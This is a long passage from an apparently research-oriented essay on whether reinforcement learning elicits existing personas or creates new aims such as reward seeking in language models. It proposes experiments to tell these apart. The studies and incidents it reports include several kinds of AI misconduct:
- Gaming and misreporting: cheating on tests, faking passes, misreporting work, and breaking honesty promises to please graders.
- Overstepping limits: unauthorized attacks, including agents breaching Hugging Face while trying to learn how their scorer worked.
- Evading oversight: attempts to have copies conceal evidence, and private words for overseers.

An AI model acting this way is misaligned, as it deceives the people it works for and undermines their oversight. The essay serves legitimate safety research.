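The result fits persona selection well. A programmer who fakes a passing test for a user who wanted working code is being dishonest, so rewarding the fake should strengthen a dishonest character, who may go on to misbehave elsewhere. If the prompt permits hacks, a programmer who fakes the test is only being obedient. It is hard to explain the difference by reward alone, because the reward is identical in both cases.

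Højmark and colleagues offer another explanation, that a model rewarded for hacking learns to distinguish the grader's approval from doing the task properly, and then pursues the approval. When the prompt permits hacking, what the developer asks for is closer to what the grader rewards, so the model has less reason to learn the distinction. This would explain why inoculation works without appealing to the model's character.

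The study also does not show how much of the effect came from reward, because the researchers first gave the model documents about hacks. Documents can change behavior without any demonstrations. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Llama Nemotron, an open model, learned from documents that it added type hints (notes on what kind of data a function expects) to its code only when under evaluation. It then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. Documents about hacks might likewise have given Anthropic's model a picture of itself as one that hacks, which reward then reinforced.

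This means the study is better evidence about what happens once a model hacks than about whether reward alone would produce the hacking or the character behind it. It doesn't make the experiment unrealistic, since a base model has probably read about reward hacking anyway.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, tested for reward seeking more directly. If a model is seeking reward, changing its beliefs about its grader should change its behavior, so they measured how much those beliefs causally affected behavior.

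To alter the models' beliefs, the researchers fine-tuned them on invented articles, memos and other documents, about 4,600 for each belief. A model trained only on the claim that graders like double quotation marks in code might infer that users like them too. So one copy of the model was trained on documents saying that the grader preferred double quotes and users preferred single ones, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so the models had no behavior to imitate.

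Let *R*₁ be how often the first copy uses double quotes and *R*₂ how often the second copy does. The measure is the gap in log-odds,

Δ = log(*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)) − log(*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂)).

A positive value means the model sides with the grader against the user. Log-odds are useful because the rate of a behavior that already occurs 95 percent of the time can't rise by 20 percentage points, however strong the influence. As a check, the researchers trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

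They then applied it to checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 from its reinforcement learning run. These checkpoints had received no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favor of the grader grew from early to late checkpoints. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against EU law, so the late model had not simply become better at acting on documents in general.

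In a more worrying test, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task. The documents gave the grader and OpenAI's leadership opposite preferences, so when the grader rewarded honesty, the leadership preferred finishing the task.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
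| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The belief that the grader rewarded completion increased the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one.

This is hard to explain as a learned trick, because the late model had never practiced responding to these documents and it switched between opposite behaviors. A generally dishonest character doesn't fit well either, since it would not become so much more honest when a grader approved of honesty. A person who badly wants an examiner's approval would change in this way, so the experiment supports reward seeking, but the reward seeker could still be a persona.

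The definition also covers a model that pleases its grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. The trend varied across evaluations, nearly all of which involved coding. In the promise test, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking at the early checkpoint to well below its original rate, so they may have made honesty more prominent in general. The early checkpoint often broke promises even without the documents, so training increased the grader's influence more than the model's willingness to break promises.

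Someone reading the models' reasoning would probably have missed much of this change. On tests designed to bring out reward seeking, two checkpoints from the o3 run reasoned openly about graders in about 30 and 32 percent of transcripts. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's internal activity distinguishes environments that are easy to hack from those that aren't. The distinction became stronger during training, and suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward.

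Explicit training in reward hacking had a similar effect. On average, beliefs about the grader shifted behavior by 33 percentage points in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b and by 86 in a version trained to hack. The trained version had evidently learned more than a set of exploits. The unmodified model was also considerably sensitive to graders, even though nobody had deliberately trained it to cheat.

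### GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating

In June, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that cheating had made one of its main measurements almost useless for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

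| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement, but their spread shows that the model cheated on many of the long tasks that affect the estimate most. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

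If the cheating is a local habit, it would be a set of exploits that had worked in similar coding environments. METR thinks that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, which fits a habit with triggers. If the cheating comes from a persona, the model might resemble a contestant who treats the test as a puzzle to beat by any means, and such a character would also respond to wording. Reward seeking most directly explains the model's attempts to find out about hidden tests, since their content matters mainly to someone concerned with the score.

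OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehavior. Concealment is more than a simple trick for passing tests, but a model playing a guilty character and a model seeking reward would both have reasons for it. METR was mainly measuring capability and did not try to distinguish between these motives.

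METR was somewhat reassured that the misconduct was so overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the models might only have learned to hide their misconduct. A falling rate of misconduct would therefore be ambiguous evidence about goals. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

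### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines about 1,300 transcripts and a large collection of the agents' messages. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both safety organizations. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

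OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them began communicating on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. The instructions required each agent to break into a program through one specified weakness, and the benchmark's creators estimate that this can't be done for 30 to 40 percent of the programs.

The agents soon found a way to work out the required answers without doing the tasks. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any answer they had obtained improperly. So they spent days trying to deceive or tamper with it, and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no scorer that read transcripts, and the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the answers they had.

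This resembles an unplanned version of Højmark and colleagues' experiment, since a belief about the grader governed what hundreds of agents did. An agent that only wanted to follow its instructions would have reported that the task was impossible. An AI-assisted review of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack found that 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. Wijk and colleagues had little time to check these labels, and the agents that helped with the review ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation.

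But a desire for one's own high score doesn't explain all of the agents' behavior. Agents shared discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and some ran experiments for the group that could ruin their own tasks. One of these reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero," so by its own estimate it may have been risking little. Another agent abandoned an experiment it had proposed because the risk to its own task seemed too high. The agents often behaved as if they wanted a high score but would also help their peers, especially when they had little left to lose.

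A persona better explains the agents' loyalty, excitement and occasional scruples. Agents wrote about helping "peers" and the "collective". One declined to join the attack because it considered it malicious. Another asked the group whether it could email a dataset's owner for access, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering. People in hacking groups probably have similar arguments, and pretraining text contains many stories about such groups. Still, ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did, and more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in.

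There is also a good case that habits learned in training could account for much of the coordination. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorized message boards during training since May. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in some settings, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another. Training would also have rewarded persistence on difficult tasks. However, the work on an imagined scorer required the agents to reason about a situation that was at least partly new.

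Reward seeking seems the best single explanation of the agents' goals, with learned habits and a recognizably human character affecting how they pursued them. But the evidence comes mostly from what the agents wrote in their reasoning, and Højmark and colleagues warn that such reasoning often doesn't correspond neatly to the final action. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it had trained the research model, and the investigators could not run that model themselves.

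### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced in late September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had also sometimes misreported what it had done.

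According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model was also less prone to "model laziness", which means giving up when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this greater persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorized actions.

That trade-off makes a local habit the simplest explanation for the scope problem. If training rewards finished work and seldom penalizes a model for going ahead without permission, the model will do so more often, even without a new aim. The false reports are harder to explain this way. They could come from a character like an overeager contractor who hides shortcuts from a client, or from a model that had learned to write whatever makes its work look complete to a grader. OpenAI had not identified the cause when it made the announcement.

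The UK's AI Security Institute had tested an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated cybersecurity work. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorized attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which took a smaller set of tests. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of bounds, then went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. People often make such excuses, so a persona could easily produce them, and so could a habit of persistence that the model justifies as it goes along. This case shows less sign of reward seeking than the Hugging Face case. The institute added that the model's awareness of being in a simulation may have affected its behavior.

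In a separate incident on September 20, an internal OpenAI model reached a public chatbot during training, although its environment was meant to be offline. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Misconduct during training is relevant to a model's goals because a successful breach could earn reward and so become more likely, though a single incident doesn't show whether that happened.

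### The missing comparison

None of this evidence compares a heavily trained model with the same model before reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues come closest, and their results show that reward seeking can increase during reinforcement learning. But their early o3 checkpoint had already had some of this training, so its modest sensitivity to the grader could have come from pretraining or from the first part of the run.

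Comparisons between released models are a poor substitute, because successive models differ in much more than how much reinforcement learning they received. A newer model is usually more capable, so it may find exploits that an older one would have missed even if both had the same aims. Its pretraining text may also contain more about AI systems that cheat. Tice and colleagues (2026), cited by Marks and colleagues, found that adding descriptions of malign AI behavior to pretraining data made the resulting assistant behave worse. Some of the increase from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra could have arisen this way.

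Testing the base model would be awkward because the worked examples or light fine-tuning it needs to use tools might themselves introduce a persona. The comparison would be more informative if the experimenters gave the base model the same documents about graders and asked it to continue an agent's transcript from the point where the agent has to choose.

Knowing what the reward reinforced would also help. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask whether misconduct can be traced to specific reinforcement learning runs and whether it emerged suddenly. A record of which exploits earned reward, and when, could show whether agents were repeating ones they had practiced or inventing new ones in pursuit of a score.

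OpenAI may soon be able to make part of this comparison. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behavior. Two models with the same pretraining and different rewards would show much more clearly what the rewards had changed, particularly if outside researchers could test both and the base model.

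## Observations that would show something new was created

Several measurements from reinforcement learning runs look like early signs of new goals, but the elicitation account can also explain most of them. Researchers need experiments in which the two sides expect different results, and they have already run small versions of some.

### Reasoning about graders in o3

While reasoning, OpenAI's o3 sometimes remarked that a scenario looked like an alignment test. Apollo Research and OpenAI described this in a joint study in September 2025 and found that the remarks influenced how often the model misbehaved. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI traced the remarks to a period of reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. During that period, the rate of such remarks on alignment evaluations rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although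 the training included no alignment tasks.

The remarks belong to a broader habit that OpenAI calls metagaming, reasoning about rewards, graders or oversight outside the scenario's story. On an impossible coding task, for example, the model speculated about hidden tests that might run after it submitted its answer. Metagaming rose on both alignment and capability evaluations. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming became steadily more common while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant. The model also didn't get significantly better at telling evaluations from real use when the researchers asked it about transcripts afterwards. OpenAI takes this as a possible sign that training made the model more inclined to think about evaluation, not better at recognizing one.

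Incentives also affected how much the model reasoned about being evaluated. One scenario included information that scoring above a threshold on a quiz would block the model's deployment, and this reasoning increased a lot over training. There was no such increase in the version where scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

A rise from 2 to 20.6 percent multiplies the odds by about 13, which is well within what the elicitation account allows for a habit the model already had. But the measurements start at an early reinforcement learning checkpoint, so they don't show whether the base model had the habit.

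OpenAI found no case in which the model took on a misaligned persona, which is harder to explain on the elicitation account. It also found no misaligned answers on some of the questions that researchers use to detect emergent misalignment. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare during this stretch, so training can't have rewarded cheating very often. A persona could still be responsible, but it would have to be something like a nervous exam candidate rather than a cheat.

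Safety training then affected metagaming unevenly. Between the end of this stretch and release, the rate of metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent in the log scenario, barely changed on impossible coding tasks, and rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent in the quiz scenario. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model in the log scenario behaves well for good reasons or has just stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. Checkpoints from before safety training are therefore better suited to most of the tests below.

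### Words with private meanings

During the same training period, the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more common in the model's reasoning and increasingly referred to a supposed grader or overseer. The model also used "Redwood", the name of a safety research organization, for various things related to evaluation or deception. The researchers needed extensive manual review to find these terms because they are ordinary words used in unusual ways.

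The base model presumably didn't supply these usages in exactly this form, but they are a small novelty. "Scoreboard" is a natural metaphor for a grader, and people who work together develop slang like this all the time. One could measure how new the vocabulary is by showing the base model part of a transcript and asking what "scoreboard" refers to. If it can tell from context, the word is slang that a good reader would pick up. If it can't, even after many examples, training has produced something closer to a code. (This test is an inference, not a published proposal.)

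The persona selection model also makes no clear prediction about unreadable reasoning. Marks and colleagues think reasoning should stay readable if the network treats it as the Assistant's own thinking. But the network might instead treat it as scratch work for simulating the Assistant, in which case nothing would keep it readable.

Reasoning can become hard to follow for a duller reason, which is that the model has stopped using it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, developed a measure of how much an answer depends on the reasoning before it. They cut off a chain of *T* tokens after the first *k* and make the model answer at once. If *p*ₖ is the probability it then gives to its original answer, and *p*_T is the probability with the full chain, the causal importance of the reasoning is

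CIR = (1/*T*) Σₖ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are (here, two coins with those chances of heads). If the model is 90 percent sure of its answer from the first token onward, CIR is 0. If it gives the answer a probability of 0.1 for the first half of the chain and 0.9 for the second half, CIR is about 0.27 bits.

For their other measure, sufficiency, they delete the answer from the reasoning and ask another model to work it out, once from the reasoning alone and once with the question as well. The reasoning is sufficient if both guesses agree.

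Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle. The causal importance of the model's written reasoning fell on 19 of them, and its sufficiency fell on 17. Where both ended up very low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning usually did about as well or better, so the written reasoning had become unnecessary. Both measures reliably rose only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

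The two measures would be more useful together. Reasoning with low importance and low sufficiency is probably filler. In reasoning with high importance and low sufficiency, the model would be relying on text that an outsider can't follow. If such reasoning became common during a long run, it would suggest that training had created a private notation, provided that the outside reader was capable enough to follow the subject. It is again an inference that the measures can test the elicitation account in this way.

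### The Assistant outside chat

Outside the chat format, a trained model's output mostly looks like a base model's. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a request for a cat poem as a notebook file. The exceptions are more informative. In the coin-flip experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5, unlike its base model, favored the result that led to the task it preferred. Marks and colleagues repeated this with 50 prompts that combined five tasks the model liked with five it disliked. They also swapped which task went with heads, so a bias toward the word "heads" can't explain the result.

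They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a document titled as instructions for making anthrax, with the first step filled in and the second left blank. There was no user or Assistant in the document, but the model still changed the subject every time.

So later training did more than adjust how one character speaks in one kind of transcript. But the Assistant has both preferences in ordinary conversation, and its traits may just carry over into other text. A preference that appeared outside chat and that the Assistant didn't have would be much harder to explain this way.

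Internal features are similarly ambiguous. The share that appears only after later training is small, but its size is a poor guide to its importance. Even 1 percent of an autoencoder with 2.1 million features, the size used on GPT-4o, would be 21,000 features. Familiar features are also easier to find. A feature for sarcasm is active on sarcastic sentences, which anyone can recognize. If reinforcement learning created a feature that tracked how much unverified work an agent had done since its last test run, a researcher looking through ordinary text might see no pattern in it and discard it as noise. Marks and colleagues say they have no good way to tell whether the new features extend the Assistant or represent something learned from scratch.

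One possible test, inferred from these results, is to fit the autoencoder to long agent sessions as well as ordinary text. Researchers could then switch off the features found only in the trained model and, as a control, an equal number of equally active inherited features. If the elicitation account is right, losing the new features should mostly affect refusals and formatting. If training has built new skills or aims, losing the new features should hurt performance on long tasks, or make the model less sensitive to graders, more than losing the inherited ones does. Autoencoders never capture everything, so the result would depend on whether this one captured the new mechanisms.

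### Checkpoints from a single run

Measurements like those on o3 lack the base model. Researchers who add it should give it the best prompt they can find, worked examples, and light fine-tuning on how to call tools, using practice tasks unlike those in the test. The test tasks should also have been created after the pretraining data was collected.

Under the elicitation account, a base model prepared in this way should solve nearly everything the last checkpoint solves, given a practical number of attempts (a high pass@k at a stated *k*). If reinforcement learning adds capabilities, the base model should fall further behind with each checkpoint, and extra attempts should do little to close the gap.

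A widening gap could still come from reliability alone, since small improvements on each step add up over a long task. To check this, researchers could divide the trained model's successful rollouts into stages and start the base model at the beginning of each one, with the earlier work already done. Suppose a task has 20 stages and the base model completes each of them about half the time. It would almost never finish the whole task, even though it can do every part. If it instead completes 19 stages easily and fails the other in thousands of attempts, that stage is the place to look for a new ability. This design is also an inference, and its weakness is that the trained model's earlier work may contain hints that make the next stage easier.

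To test whether reinforcement learning created a new goal, researchers could try to recreate the late checkpoint's behavior without it. They would fine-tune the base model on a small amount of writing by a character who cares a great deal about marks, leaving out code, AI graders and hidden tests. If the resulting model looks for hidden tests, changes its behavior when it learns what a grader likes, and keeps its promises when the grader rewards honesty, then the base model could already play such a character, and reinforcement learning probably selected it. If the researchers tried many characters and none produced all three behaviors, the case for a new goal would be stronger, though they might have missed the right character.

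### Different starting points, same reward

If developers trained several different base models in the same environments and all of them ended up with the same aim, that would not by itself show that training created the aim. Conditioning also makes different priors converge when the evidence is strong, just as jurors with different hunches will agree after watching a clear video of the crime.

Convergence between models that started with different motives is more informative when reward favors neither motive. In the formula for the KL-penalized optimum, two motives that lead to the same reward keep their relative odds, so the models should stay different.

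*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this. A model acts as a dispatcher and picks one of five ships for a trading run, either to maximize profit or to follow a charter of seven rules. The researchers first trained models on 190 million tokens of documents about one kind of dispatcher or the other, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later pointed to different ships, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the model trained on profit documents chose profit 92 percent of the time. As the elicitation account predicts, the training on documents settled which motive the models followed, which the fine-tuning examples had left open.

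In a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters, the charter documents produced an uplift of 34 percent over a control model after supervised examples, but only 8 percent after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The control and charter models both learned to prefer profit, although the reward hadn't favored it. When the models could reason in writing, 256 steps of reinforcement learning slightly reduced the documents' effect. The charter model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose profit.

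This looks like convergence that the prior can't explain, but it may instead reflect how hard each motive is to act on. Finding the most profitable ship is a simpler calculation than checking seven rules. A model that has to answer at once may apply the charter badly, in which case the two motives don't earn equal reward. A fair version of the experiment would use motives that are equally easy to act on.

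The same question matters for aims that could be dangerous. OpenAI suggests that reinforcement learning with a lot of compute might lead different models to metagaming, because thinking about how they will be graded helps them earn reward in almost any environment. One could test this by training base models from several developers in the same environments and regularly measuring their sensitivity to graders, though this test is an inference. On the elicitation account, differences between the models should persist wherever reward is neutral, but if training creates aims, those differences should shrink as training continues. But most base models were trained on much of the same internet text, including a lot by and about earlier AI assistants, so they may share the relevant characters from the start.

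### Changing the AI characters in pretraining

Researchers can avoid that problem by controlling the text about AI in a base model's training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied only that text. Some versions included added documents, about 1 percent of the data, that described AIs choosing well or badly in high-stakes situations. The test questions offered an aligned and a misaligned action, such as building a successor loyal to its developers' goals or one loyal to the model's own. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any further training.

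| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions the documents were based on | Other questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Misaligned examples added | 51 | 40 |
| Aligned examples added | 9 | 6 |

After supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on aligned examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The misaligned examples had a less predictable effect. The model trained on them throughout pretraining behaved better than the ordinary one after later training, but other ways of adding such text caused lasting harm.

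Tice and colleagues did not try outcome-based reinforcement learning, and they list the effect of heavier post-training as an open question. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tries to answer it. OpenAI took three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. It trained one on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents and another on the same amount of the misaligned ones, and gave the third neither. It then put all three through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

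On the questions Tice and colleagues wrote, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On more realistic chat evaluations, the models trained on either kind of document behaved at least as well as the third model, and the one trained on misaligned documents did best on one benchmark. On agentic evaluations, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document might make alignment failures more salient to a model and so help it learn good behavior from reinforcement learning.

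This could mean that heavy training erased a character, or that the documents never affected agentic behavior. To tell which, researchers would have to run the same agentic tests before the first reinforcement learning update.

The documents may also have been added too late in training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes adding first-person reflections on values to about 10 percent of pretraining documents. The reflections improved the model's choices in dilemmas about AI risk when they were included from the start of pretraining, but not when they appeared only in midtraining. But Tice and colleagues found that late additions gave most of the benefit. OpenAI lists adding the documents earlier as something to try.

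A result from Anthropic is more encouraging for the elicitation account. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a Claude model on documents about its constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have) and stories about admirable AIs. The model's rate of blackmail in a test scenario fell from 65 to 19 percent. They report that improvements of this kind persisted through reinforcement learning. However, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, describe the later training as reinforcement learning for harmlessness. If so, that training pushed in the same direction as the documents, whereas the elicitation account requires the improvements to survive training that doesn't.

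The decisive experiment would vary the amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on aligned, misaligned or ordinary text about AI would each be tested before reinforcement learning, after a small amount, and after ten and a hundred times that amount. If the Assistant is a character from pretraining, differences between the models should persist in behavior that the training neither rewards nor penalizes. If heavy training replaces the character, the differences should shrink as training increases, even in that behavior. Testing agentic tasks would require larger models than those of Tice and colleagues, which could not use tools. OpenAI also recommends controlling for evaluation awareness, because documents about AI safety could teach a model to recognize tests.

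### Reframing a task

If training works by providing evidence about a character, training on the same behavior should generalize differently when that behavior implies something different about the character. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows this for light training. Two models were first trained on documents about different intended values, then given identical alignment fine-tuning, and they ended up with different values.

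Other experiments suggest that the effect is fragile. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 dispatching examples with ones that favored profit, the charter model went from following the charter 90 percent of the time to 13 percent. In conversation it still endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so asking the model about its values can't show whether the character survived. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not protect a model against emergent misalignment from reward hacking.

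Khursheed and colleagues trained an open model to follow a constitution, then rewarded it for breaking the rules. The earlier training slowed the model in learning to answer harmful requests, but didn't stop it from learning to do so or to hack coding tasks. Before giving a harmful answer, the model would usually argue that its rules didn't cover the case. This could be the behavior of a character who rationalizes, which is common in pretraining text, or it could be behavior driven by reward, with the character shaping only the excuses.

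Inoculation prompting is the obvious tool for testing heavier runs, but a prompt that permits cheating also makes cheating more common from the start, which leaves training less to reinforce. Matched prompts would avoid this. One might say that the user wants to see how the tests can be fooled, and the other that the user must not find out about the cheating. Researchers would adjust the wording until both prompts produced the same amount of cheating before training, then apply the same reward for the same number of steps.

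The persona selection model predicts that the second model will become more dishonest elsewhere than the first, and that this difference will remain in long runs. If heavy training mainly teaches a model to pursue whatever the grader rewards, the two models should become more alike as training continues. The comparison is still confounded, because the first prompt brings the user's wishes closer to the grader's. A third prompt in which the user openly objects to the cheating would help separate deceit from disobedience. The matched design is an inference from the existing experiments.

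### Aims that outlast a character

The strongest evidence against the persona selection model would be a single aim that kept appearing across characters who had no reason to share it. The available evidence mostly points the other way. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more in a test scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude, so some of the model's good behavior was evidently tied to the Claude character.

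A similar test could look for reward seeking. Researchers would ask a heavily trained agent to play a lazy clerk, a proud craftsman and a rebel who despises exams, and give each the same programming job with a flawed test. They would also train copies of the agent on invented documents with opposite claims about what the grader favors, as in the o3 experiments. The craftsman should ignore the grader, and the rebel might defy it. If all three characters shifted toward whatever the grader was described as favoring, their personalities would not explain it. The cause could be a new aim in the network or a simple router that serves such an aim. The Assistant's own traits could also leak into the roles, so the researchers would need to measure how strongly its other traits, such as politeness, appear in all three.

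The coin-flip experiment could be adapted outside chat. The two outcomes would lead to equally pleasant tasks, one with an automatic grader and one that nobody will score. An Assistant that says it doesn't care about grading should have no preference between them. If the base model gives both outcomes equal probability and later checkpoints increasingly predict the one that leads to the graded task, training has added a preference that the Assistant doesn't profess. The shift might still be a harmless association, since graded tasks are more common in training, so the prompts should also include pairs in which the Assistant is sure to fail the graded task.

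Both designs are inferences. In the table, "inferred" marks a design without a published source, and "extends" marks one that builds on a published experiment.

| Observation | If training draws out what was there | If training creates something new | Main confound | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late checkpoints against a well-prepared base model | Base model nearly catches up within a practical number of attempts | Gap widens, with some stages the base model never completes | Unreliability over long tasks | Inferred |
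| Base model fine-tuned on an exam-obsessed character | Reproduces the late checkpoint's behavior | No character reproduces it | Researchers may miss the right character | Inferred |
| Reasoning that affects answers but outsiders can't follow | Stays rare | Becomes common in long runs | Reader too weak for the subject | Extends Yu and colleagues |
| Switching off features found only after training | Mostly affects refusals and format | Damages long tasks or sensitivity to graders | Autoencoder misses new machinery | Inferred |
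| Different base models, same environments | Differences last where reward is neutral | Differences shrink even there | Shared pretraining text, or one aim easier to act on | Extends Baines and colleagues |
| Different AI characters in pretraining, then more reinforcement learning | Effect survives where reward is neutral | Effect fades as training increases | Effect may never have reached agentic tasks | Open question in Tice and colleagues, partly tested by OpenAI |
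| Matched framings of one rewarded shortcut | Framing still changes how the model generalizes | Models become alike | Framing also changes what the user wants | Inferred |
| One job under incompatible characters | Conduct follows the character | All shift toward the grader | Leakage from the Assistant | Inferred |
| Coin flip between graded and ungraded tasks | No preference, as in the base model | Preference for graded tasks grows | Graded tasks more familiar | Extends Marks and colleagues |
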